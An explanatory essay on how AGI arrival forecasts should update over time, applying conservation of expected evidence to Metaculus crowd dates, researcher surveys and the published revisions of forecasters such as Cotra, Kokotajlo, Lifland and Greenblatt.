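Suppose it is the start of 2027 and a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived before. This 5% is the hazard rate. The chance that AGI comes within 15 years, by the end of 2041, is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 53.7%. If 2027 passes without AGI, 14 years are left and the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51.2%. The fall is balanced by the 5% chance that AGI would arrive during 2027 and take the credence to 100%:

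0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 51.23% = 53.67%.

The mean date of AGI should stay the same on average, even if it moves later in most years. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, starting in 2026, the average wait is 20 years and the mean date is 2046. After a year without AGI, the average wait is still 20 years, so the mean moves to 2047. But there was a 5% chance that AGI would arrive during that year, which would have made the date 2027. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average 0.05 × 2027 + 0.95 × 2047 = 2046.

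Anyone who looks back over old AGI forecasts is doing so in a world where AGI hasn't arrived. There is a 60% chance that ten years pass without AGI. If they do, the forecaster will have moved their mean date later ten times in a row, to 2056, without making a mistake, and their credence in AGI by the end of 2041 will have fallen to 22.6%.

The same drift affects any timeline with a finite mean. If AGI arrived in the coming year, the date would jump forward, so in all the other cases it has to go back on average. Let p be the chance of AGI in the coming year, and let D be the number of years between an arrival in that year and the present mean date. The average delay in the other cases is

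D × p/(1 − p).

For the forecaster above, this is 19 × 0.05/0.95 = 1 year. With a 1% chance of AGI in the coming year and the same D, it is about ten weeks. The drift grows with the chance that AGI arrives soon.

A forecaster whose mean date moved earlier during a year without AGI must therefore have seen other evidence that moved it earlier by more than the lack of AGI moved it later. To keep 2046 at the start of 2028, the first forecaster has to raise their hazard rate from 5% to about 5.3%, and to move the date to 2041, they have to raise it to about 7.1%. Someone who moves their date earlier several years in a row needs new evidence each year that AI is progressing faster than they expected.

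Progress that arrives on schedule can be part of the news that a forecaster updates on. If a builder expects to finish a house in twelve months, a month of work that goes to plan leaves the expected completion date unchanged, while a month without work delays it. Likewise, a forecaster who expects a trend to lead to AGI by a certain date can keep that date only if the trend continues.

The forecaster with the 5% hazard was sure of that figure, but someone who is unsure learns a little from each year without AGI, because a long wait suggests that AGI is harder than they thought. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, bases a forecast on this idea. In its simplest version, each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and each year without success lowers the estimate of that chance. Epoch AI's explainer,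 *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1 in 100 and falls to 1 in 200 after 100 years without success.

In that example, the chance of still waiting after n years is 99/(99 + n). The median is 99 years away at the start and 199 years away after a century without AGI, so each year without AGI moves the median date two years later. With a known hazard, it would move one year later. The mean wait is always infinite, even though AGI is certain to arrive eventually, because the chance of still waiting shrinks so slowly. As Epoch AI notes, Davidson's framework leaves out evidence about how close AI systems already are to AGI. In the calendar-year version, a year without AGI can only lengthen the timeline, so a forecaster who starts from it and later moves their dates earlier must be relying on other evidence.

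Some forecasters give the number of years remaining instead of a date. If the mean date is conserved, this number should fall by one each year on average, but it needn't fall in a history where AGI hasn't arrived yet. For example, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait stays at 20 years until it arrives. *Broad Timelines* includes a graph of Metaculus forecasts in which the time remaining falls from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that drop, so the forecast date moved about 40 years earlier.

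### Reading a published change

Readers need to know which summary of a forecast has changed, such as the median or the most likely year, before they can judge the forecaster. Early in 2026, several newspapers reported that AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, had pushed its date back. The group replied that the articles had compared its old most likely year with the result of running a new model once, with every input set to its median value. That result can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, since Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but readers couldn't work out the size of the change from the two published numbers.

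Subtracting one median from another can also mislead, as a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out. Suppose weak and strong AGI are equally likely to arrive in 2028 and 2050, in 2032 and 2034, or in 2040 and 2042, respectively. The medians are 2032 for weak AGI and 2042 for strong AGI, 10 years apart. But the gap between them is 22 years in one case and 2 years in the other two, so the median gap is 2 years.

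The deadline matters because the same news can lower the probability of AGI by one date and raise it by a later one. A forecaster who becomes more confident that AGI will come in the mid-2030s lowers their chance of AGI by 2030 and raises their chance of AGI by 2040. Their median might not change. Someone who hears only about the 2030 number will think the forecaster's timeline has lengthened, and someone who hears only about the 2040 number will think it has shortened.

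The median also depends on whether the forecast includes the chance that AGI never arrives. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* gives a median of around 2075 and a long tail beyond it, to allow for the collapse of civilisation, for AGI being extremely hard to build, and for a small chance that people agree not to build it for a long time. Other forecasters assume that AGI will come eventually, which makes their median earlier. For example, if the timeline with a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and 50% by 2039 includes a 10% chance of never, its median is 2039, but it would be about 2037 on the assumption that AGI does arrive.

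Forecasters can give a mean date for AGI if they leave out the possibility that it never arrives, but that mean need not stay the same on average. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to AGI in 2030, 25% to 2060 and 25% to never. Assuming AGI arrives, their mean date is 2040. They are about to learn whether 2030 is right. If it is, the mean becomes 2030, and if it isn't, the mean becomes 2060. Each outcome is equally likely, so they should expect their new mean to be 2045, five years later than their current one.

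## How have crowd and survey dates for AGI moved?

Metaculus has had two questions about the arrival of AGI open since 2020, and Yudkowsky's complaint about predictable updates concerned one of them. Each question lists a few tests, and forecasters predict when a single system will first pass all of them, not when AI will do most of the intellectual work people do.

Metaculus' easier question opened in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single program to pass a basic Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The program must also resolve ambiguous sentences with 90% accuracy, beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. It must be able to explain,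 for example, how it solved an SAT problem. Metaculus later changed the title to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), so a Metaculus date for "AGI" from 2020 may be a forecast for what the site now calls weakly general AI.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* summarizes its tests as answering expert-level questions on any subject, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. The question also has a tougher Turing test, which, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, lasts two hours and lets judges send images and audio as well as text. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 post, argues that the robotics test is probably the hardest to pass. If so, an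 AI that could do every purely intellectual job might arrive years before the question resolves.

### The Metaculus dates since 2020

The table gives the median date for each question. A dash means that the source gives no date for that question.

| When | Source | Weakly general AI (SAT maths, ambiguous sentences, a video game, basic Turing test) | First general AI (expert questions, programming, assembly, two-hour Turing test) |
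|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Alexander | 2055 | not yet open |
| 2020, after GPT-3 | Alexander | 2033 | – |
| Before Gato, May 2022 | Jotto999 (comment) | 2042 | – |
| 2023 | *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| Before December 2024 | Metaculus | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | – | April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | Metaculus | May 2027 | – |
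| 31 August 2025 | Metaculus | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | Metaculus | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | Metaculus | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | Metaculus | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | Metaculus | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first big move came in 2020, when OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 brought the forecast date for weakly general AI forward from 2055 to 2033. The date then drifted later through 2021. Alexander estimates that forecasters took about 20 years off and then put 15 back "for approximately no reason". The drift is harder to explain because researchers published much evidence that year that larger models kept getting better.

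In April 2022, Google described a language model called PaLM, and in May DeepMind described Gato. The crowd's date for weakly general AI moved more than a decade earlier. One forecaster explained that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another, Tenobrus, said the results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty. A third, who ranked among the site's top 100, thought the crowd had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field" before the change.

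Tenobrus's reason can't explain most of that fall. If someone thought a result was 90% likely, seeing it can raise their credence in AGI by a given year from 30% to at most 33%. That moves their median about three years earlier if they assign one percentage point of probability to each year.

Alexander found that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed the date much. It did get earlier at one point, however. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 on the day that market opened. That day has passed and the Metaculus question is still open. One missed median is weak evidence against the forecasts, since half of a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass before the predicted event happens.

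Since then the dates have moved both earlier and later. The general question's date was July 2032 in a copy from before December 2024 and November 2031 in another from before February 2025. It then moved up to April 2030, but was back out to June 2033 by the end of October 2025. The weak question's date moved later at every reading from August 2025 to July 2026, and was November 2027 at the November 2025 reading. In the last month of that period, the date for weakly general AI moved two months later, while the date for general AI moved about four months earlier. In the three months to October 2026, the weak question's date moved nearly one year earlier and the general question's date moved about two years earlier.

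Neither series moved only toward earlier dates. Dates mostly moved earlier over a long stretch of 2022 and 2023, but they drifted later before and after it. If that long move earlier suggests irrationality, the year in which the weak question's date kept moving later suggests it just as much.

### How much of the movement was news?

Some of that later drift should be expected simply because time passed without an arrival. On 31 August 2025, the crowd put a quarter of its probability for weakly general AI before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about a 34% chance of arrival by 20 June 2026. If nothing has arrived by then, that 34% is ruled out, and the new median is the date at which the old distribution reached 67%, around May 2029.

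The crowd's actual median on 20 June 2026 was June 2028, 14 months later than in August 2025. Ten months without AGI would alone have moved it about 25 months later, so the crowd must, on balance, have taken the news of those months as a sign of faster progress, even though its median moved later.

This estimate is rough, partly because a system that already exists may turn out to have qualified. In the October 2026 copy, the crowd put a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, which was already a month in the past. That can be consistent, because under the original rules the question resolves to the day someone first describes the system's abilities in public, even if the judges accept it only later. Some forecasters may also not have updated for a long time.

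The fall in the crowd's dates between June and October 2026 looks bigger in years than in probability. In June the crowd gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by late June 2028, and in October it gave about 59%, assuming the same even spread. The probability of general AI by February 2033 also rose from 50% to about 60%. A single change of this size is unremarkable for a coherent forecaster. For general AI, the later dates moved most. The date for a 25% chance moved one year earlier, the median moved a little over two years, and the date for a 75% chance moved nearly five, from June 2041 to October 2036.

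These October figures predate a report that alarmed many people in AI safety. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

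### What the surveys say

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is much harder to meet than the criteria in either Metaculus question.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions). The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article in Korean on whether AGI predictions can be scored).

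| Survey | What the date refers to | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | 2050s |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Better than top experts at 90% of non-physical work, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 |
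| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |

The AI Impacts series is the only one here that has moved in a single direction, although it has just four points. The 2047 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, so it is a little less trustworthy than the others. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 at the end of 2024. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that drop, and the rest came from the forecast date moving 19 years closer.

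Those dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, so they don't reflect settled opinions. The 2016 survey also asked about a list of occupations and then about the year in which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Alexander reports that Grace regarded this as another way of asking the same question, but the median answer was 2138 instead of 2061. That 77-year difference is four times as large as the change in the headline date since then.

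The same survey showed a smaller gap on an easier question, which was when AI would be able to classify images. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would be 50% said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%. Each answer is reasonable, but both can describe the same timeline only if the chance stays at exactly 50% from 2020 to 2026.

Framing effects make the date from any one survey unreliable. They distort the change between surveys less, as long as the questions stay the same, and the 2022 survey kept the 2016 wording. The series therefore provides some evidence about whether researchers have become more bullish, but little about whether they expect AGI in 2042 or a lifetime later.

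The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, as judged by whether most panellists will agree that it exists. The panel's median probability of this was 80%, and the experts' median year under that condition is 2050. A forecaster who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later.

The panel's figures are also hard to compare with the institute's earlier work. In its 2022 tournament, the institute asked about a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and answer questions across many fields, much like the harder Metaculus question. The gap between a date from that tournament and 2050 would therefore reflect the change in definition as well as any change in opinion.

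Some forecasts don't define AGI. Lee describes the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his old predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten. But "AGI 2027" has no stated test, so it's hard to see how he will grade it.

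### Why a crowd can drift when its members are coherent

The simplest cause is probably that people don't update their old forecasts. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Kokotajlo said he had not forecast on the Metaculus question for almost two years before returning to it in April and May 2022. He thought that splashy events often change forecasts because they get people to rethink the subject, even when the events contain little news.

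Suppose every member of a crowd last forecast AGI for 2045 but would now say 2035, and a random half of them revisit their forecasts each quarter. The average moves five years in the first quarter, to 2040, and the remaining five over later quarters, to 2037.5, then 2036.25, and so on. If a share s of the crowd revisits each quarter, the movement remaining after the first quarter is (1 − s)/s times the first quarter's movement, or three times as large when s is 25%. An onlooker could predict every step of the average, even though each member changes their forecast only once, by the full ten years.

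Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. By one forecaster's account, the published figure for a question with n forecasters shifts substantially after about √n new predictions, which is 17 or 18 for a question with 298 forecasters. Nearly that many arrived in one week, and the median for AGI moved from 2043 to 2039. The general question now has about 1,900 forecasters, so about 44 predictions would be enough by the same rule. The crowd can therefore respond quickly, but a sudden move may reflect only the few dozen people who happened to be active.

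The people giving the forecasts also change. The general question gained about 400 forecasters between February 2025 and June 2026, while its median moved from April 2030 to February 2033. If the newcomers were more sceptical than the existing forecasters, the median could have moved later without anyone changing their mind. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys are new each time. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

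A group's average forecast can drift even when every member updates promptly, because the average is slow to absorb members' private evidence. Suppose 1,000 forecasters start at 50% on AGI by 2035, and each reads one report a year that nobody else sees. A report is encouraging with probability 0.6 if AGI is coming by 2035 and 0.4 if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster moves to 60% if the first report is encouraging and 40% if it is discouraging. Beforehand, they consider both kinds equally likely, so they expect no change on average.

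Now suppose AGI really is coming by 2035. About 600 of the forecasters go up in the first year and 400 go down, so the crowd's average becomes

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%.

The average is about 53.8% after the second year and about 55.6% after the third. Someone who saw the first rise to 52% could work out that about 600 of the 1,000 reports were encouraging, and so be almost certain that AGI was coming by 2035 and that the average would keep rising. Yet each forecaster's own credence is a martingale, given what that forecaster has read.

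The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko turned this into a test in 2015 by checking whether the latest change in an average forecast predicts its remaining error. They found that it does for professional forecasts of inflation. When the average had just risen, it had usually not risen enough. The (1 − s)/s formula applies here too, with s now the weight each person gives to their own new information. A positive result shows that the average moves too slowly, but not that any of the forecasters reasons badly.

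It is unclear how much of this applies to AGI. Forecasters on Metaculus mostly watch the same public releases, and they can see the crowd's figure and learn from it, which should remove much of the drift. But David Johnston, the forecaster who moved to 2026 after Gato, wrote in the comments on Jotto999's post that he tended to "defer somewhat to the community". If many forecasters move their forecasts towards the crowd's last figure, the next figure will partly repeat it, and new evidence will take longer to show.

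Survey dates may drift for a reason that has little to do with evidence. Alexander discusses Platt's Law, the joke that forecasters always place transformative AI about 30 years away. Someone who picks a number of years that sounds reasonable, instead of a date, will move their date one year later every year. On the 32 narrower milestones in the AI Impacts surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, the median date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half the shift expected if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier over the same period, which Platt's Law can't explain.

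### The AGI date of Halloween 2023

One reader of the Metaculus series fitted a line to the forecasts made from the start of 2022 and extended it. The fitted date was getting earlier by 16 years per calendar year, and the line put AGI on 31 October 2023.

On that trend, the forecast date moves 16 years earlier each year while the calendar advances by one, so the time remaining shrinks by 17 years per year. At that rate, a date ten years away would arrive in about seven months. The calculation uses no information about AI except how fast people had recently been changing their forecasts.

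Other readers of the same graph disagreed about whether it showed a trend to extrapolate. One saw an upside-down V, with the date drifting later through 2021 and then falling sharply. He was puzzled that the turning point seemed to fall in December 2021, before PaLM, Gato and the other results usually credited with the drop. Another thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month. A third reading was that forecasters had made one steep update in early 2022 and hardly moved since.

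A steady slide implies that the date will keep falling, while a single step gives no basis for predicting the next change. The later figures fit the step better. Halloween 2023 passed without a system that settled either question, and the next forecasts for weakly general AI gave dates in 2027.

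## Why did individual forecasters change their dates?

A crowd's median forecast comes without reasons, but several individual forecasters have each published a series of dated forecasts and explained the changes. Their explanations fall into five kinds, and conservation of expected evidence has different implications for each.

| Reason for the change | What the rule implies |
|---|---|
| A surprising result | The forecaster may move a long way |
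| A result they expected | They may move, but their new credence can't be more than P(H)/P(E) |
| More thought, with no new evidence | They may move, but shouldn't have expected their thinking to lean one way |
| A corrected model or parameter | The old figure was wrong, and the rule neither forbids the correction nor excuses the mistake |
| A changed definition | The two figures are about different claims, so the rule can't compare them |

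Most published changes mix several of these.

### Ajeya Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she described this as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, enough to make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

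In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. If a single observation had caused the increase to 35%, she should have given that observation at most a 43% chance beforehand (15% divided by 35%). But a reader of Astral Codex Ten later pointed out that she attributed most of the change to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events.

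Most importantly, she came to think that transformative AI would require less than she had assumed. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research work would be enough, because that would speed up progress on everything else. If researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI tools that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. One commenter objected that AI research is also limited by computing power. The latest records on two hard benchmarks had come from fairly simple methods run with enormous amounts of computing power, so faster researchers might not produce proportionally faster progress.

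Cotra was still forecasting the same transformation of the economy, although this looks like a changed definition. She had changed her mind about the easiest route to that transformation, so conservation of expected evidence applies to her two probabilities. No event had revealed the new route, and she could in principle have thought of it in 2020.

She also corrected her report's estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. In her model, the effective computation available for training grows about 3.6 times a year, so the correction equals a little less than two years of growth.

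Deep learning had also kept improving as models grew, as she had mostly expected. Her report gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually produce transformative AI. If scaling was going to work, progress was unlikely to stall in the first two years, so she should have been at least roughly 80% sure that it would continue. Seeing it continue could therefore have raised her 15% to no more than about 19%, and she did treat it as a modest update. The main surprise in favour of earlier dates was that AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted, and she wasn't sure how much weight to give that.

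Other news pointed towards later dates. Companies had done less to turn language models into useful products than Cotra expected. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla showed that, to make the best use of computation, developers should train large models on more data than she had assumed in her report. Her method fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data and therefore more money. Some commenters thought the result should instead have shortened her timeline, since it showed developers how to get more from the same budget.

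Cotra wrote that her original probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" and that she wouldn't be surprised by further large changes. In January 2026 she published predictions about AI progress that year. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

### The growth rate in Bio Anchors

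Later data showed a bigger error in the 2020 report. Scott Alexander concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) that Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year, and the actual figure was about 3. Overall, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she forecast. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. With the corrected growth rates, it gives about 2030.

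Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 classifier was an easy task. Cotra had said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

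The rule allows her to correct such an error, however far the date moves. It might also have helped her notice the problem, because the report used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress. About two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said this made the model overconfident.

Suppose a model gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance if algorithms improve slowly and a 60% chance if they improve quickly. A forecaster who is 80% sure that they will improve slowly should report

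0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

If a forecaster enters only the slow rate, the model gives 10%. Learning the true rate will either leave that figure unchanged or raise it to 60%, so they should expect it to rise on average. A forecaster who enters a best guess for an uncertain quantity can therefore violate conservation of expected evidence without noticing.

### Did social pressure keep the 2020 estimate late?

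A commenter on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten wondered whether the growth rate was the real cause, and suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. The commenter thought that if Cotra had used a faster rate, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not to dishonesty.

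The reader's evidence was that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, even though she attributed it more to thought than to events. There is no obvious reason why private reflection should follow other people's opinions. The reader was suspicious of Joe Carlsmith's revised estimate of AI risk for the same reason, but acknowledged that both revisions came before ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more.

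Alexander replied that looking into the question had made him doubt this explanation. Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose another rate. She had openly rounded the study's rate down, but he thought her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded up. A calculation with the unrounded rate supports him. The study's halving time of 16 months means an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Using it would have raised the model's overall growth from 3.6 to about 4.6 times a year, still less than half the actual 10.7.

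The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 post lists about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none of them simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress, so in 2020 a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date. This is a good reply to the claim that she had no room for choice, but it shows only that pressure could have affected the result, not that it did. The reader also admitted that the theory is worryingly hard to disprove. Another commenter had often tried adjusting forecasts for people's supposed motives, and had found such adjustments easy to justify but actively misleading.

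Cotra described pressures in both directions. She thought she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because a big change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. But most of her social circle expected AI soon. She constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, and she spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI moved fast. A forecaster who knows that pressure is holding their estimate back can expect the estimate to move when the pressure lifts, so they should move it now. Cotra didn't know which pressure was stronger, so she couldn't tell which way to correct.

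### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, have unusually long forecasting records. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI that matches top human experts. The AI Futures Project compiled the figures up to January 2026. The group said that by April both medians had shifted earlier by a year and a half, so the last row subtracts that amount.

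| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | None |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland thought the AI field attracted people with short timelines, and discounted their views |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – | None, but Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
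| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 | Lifland: early results from a new forecasting model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: results from the model |
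| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in programming |

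The largest changes are the least well explained. Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier during 2020, and the group's history gives no reason. The change may also be partly due to a different definition, because his November figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Lifland's largest change was 12 years, between 2022 and 2024, and he says he has forgotten exactly why he made it. Without a record from the time, nobody can tell how much of either change was a response to surprising evidence and how much was a correction of an earlier mistake.

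Kokotajlo then kept his median in 2027 for about two years, through the release of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. He has said that events after he joined OpenAI went mostly as he expected, and if so, he was right not to move much. When he moved to 2028 in February 2025, he gave the argument about benchmarks as the main reason. But he added that he probably found it convincing only because his intuitions had already been shaped by events such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model). A forecaster may sincerely credit an argument for a change that was mostly due to evidence, so even when a change is well documented, it is hard to tell how much of it came from new reasoning and how much from unexpected events.

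The two records aren't independent. In his 2022 *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland listed Kokotajlo's work among his reasons for moving his date to 2050, along with surprising mathematics results and reflection on his own hesitations. Three years later, Kokotajlo changed his date because of an argument that Lifland had helped develop.

### The 2026 updates

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2026, forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

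The group based this forecast on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters estimate how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need and how fast horizons are doubling. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They gave three reasons: METR had revised its test, new models had continued the fast trend since 2024, and the group had analysed the older data more closely.

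Models that continued the trend were at least partly a surprise to the forecasters, because their old estimate of 5.5 months was slower than that trend. They also said that progress in programming over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected.

Kokotajlo also reduced the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He changed his estimate of what it takes to build an Automated Coder, not his definition of one, so the rule still applies. Tripling a horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. The lower requirement could therefore account for roughly a third of his total change, or less if doublings get faster over time.

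The same evidence may have been counted twice here, because Opus 4.6 helped to shorten the estimated doubling time and also led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. Both changes are justified if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested. If it was impressive only because its horizon was longer, lowering the requirement counts the same progress again.

The group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated AI research soon. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one arriving by then, so some researchers expecting it must be evidence for it. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, but an AI company nearly always has some optimists, so hearing from them can't justify much of a change.

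In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers at these companies work twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to roughly May 2028.

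The forecasters were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs to confirm their existing views, although they had mostly tried not to look at the results first. This possible bias limits how much confidence the agreement should add.

In its August update, AI Futures Project also changed what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and some of its forecasters were already making that assumption. The others would give an earlier date under the new wording even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

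Ramez Naam disputes the evidence behind these dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. According to Naam, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If he's right, the test improvement behind the April update was real but was given too much weight.

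### Greenblatt's two changes of direction

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. A possible sign of this would have been a model that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time by about August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that this didn't happen. The length of task that models could complete half the time had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but much larger training runs hadn't produced any very large jumps.

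The missing jump was evidence for longer timelines, and Greenblatt is one of the few forecasters who said so publicly. In the copy on Redwood Research's blog, he also extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days that AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point, but he wasn't very confident in such a long extrapolation.

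In 2026 he moved the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He changed his mind largely because of AI's performance on very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. If new evidence explains the whole change, he should have given that evidence at most about a 50% chance beforehand. That is quite possible, since he had just seen a year without big jumps.

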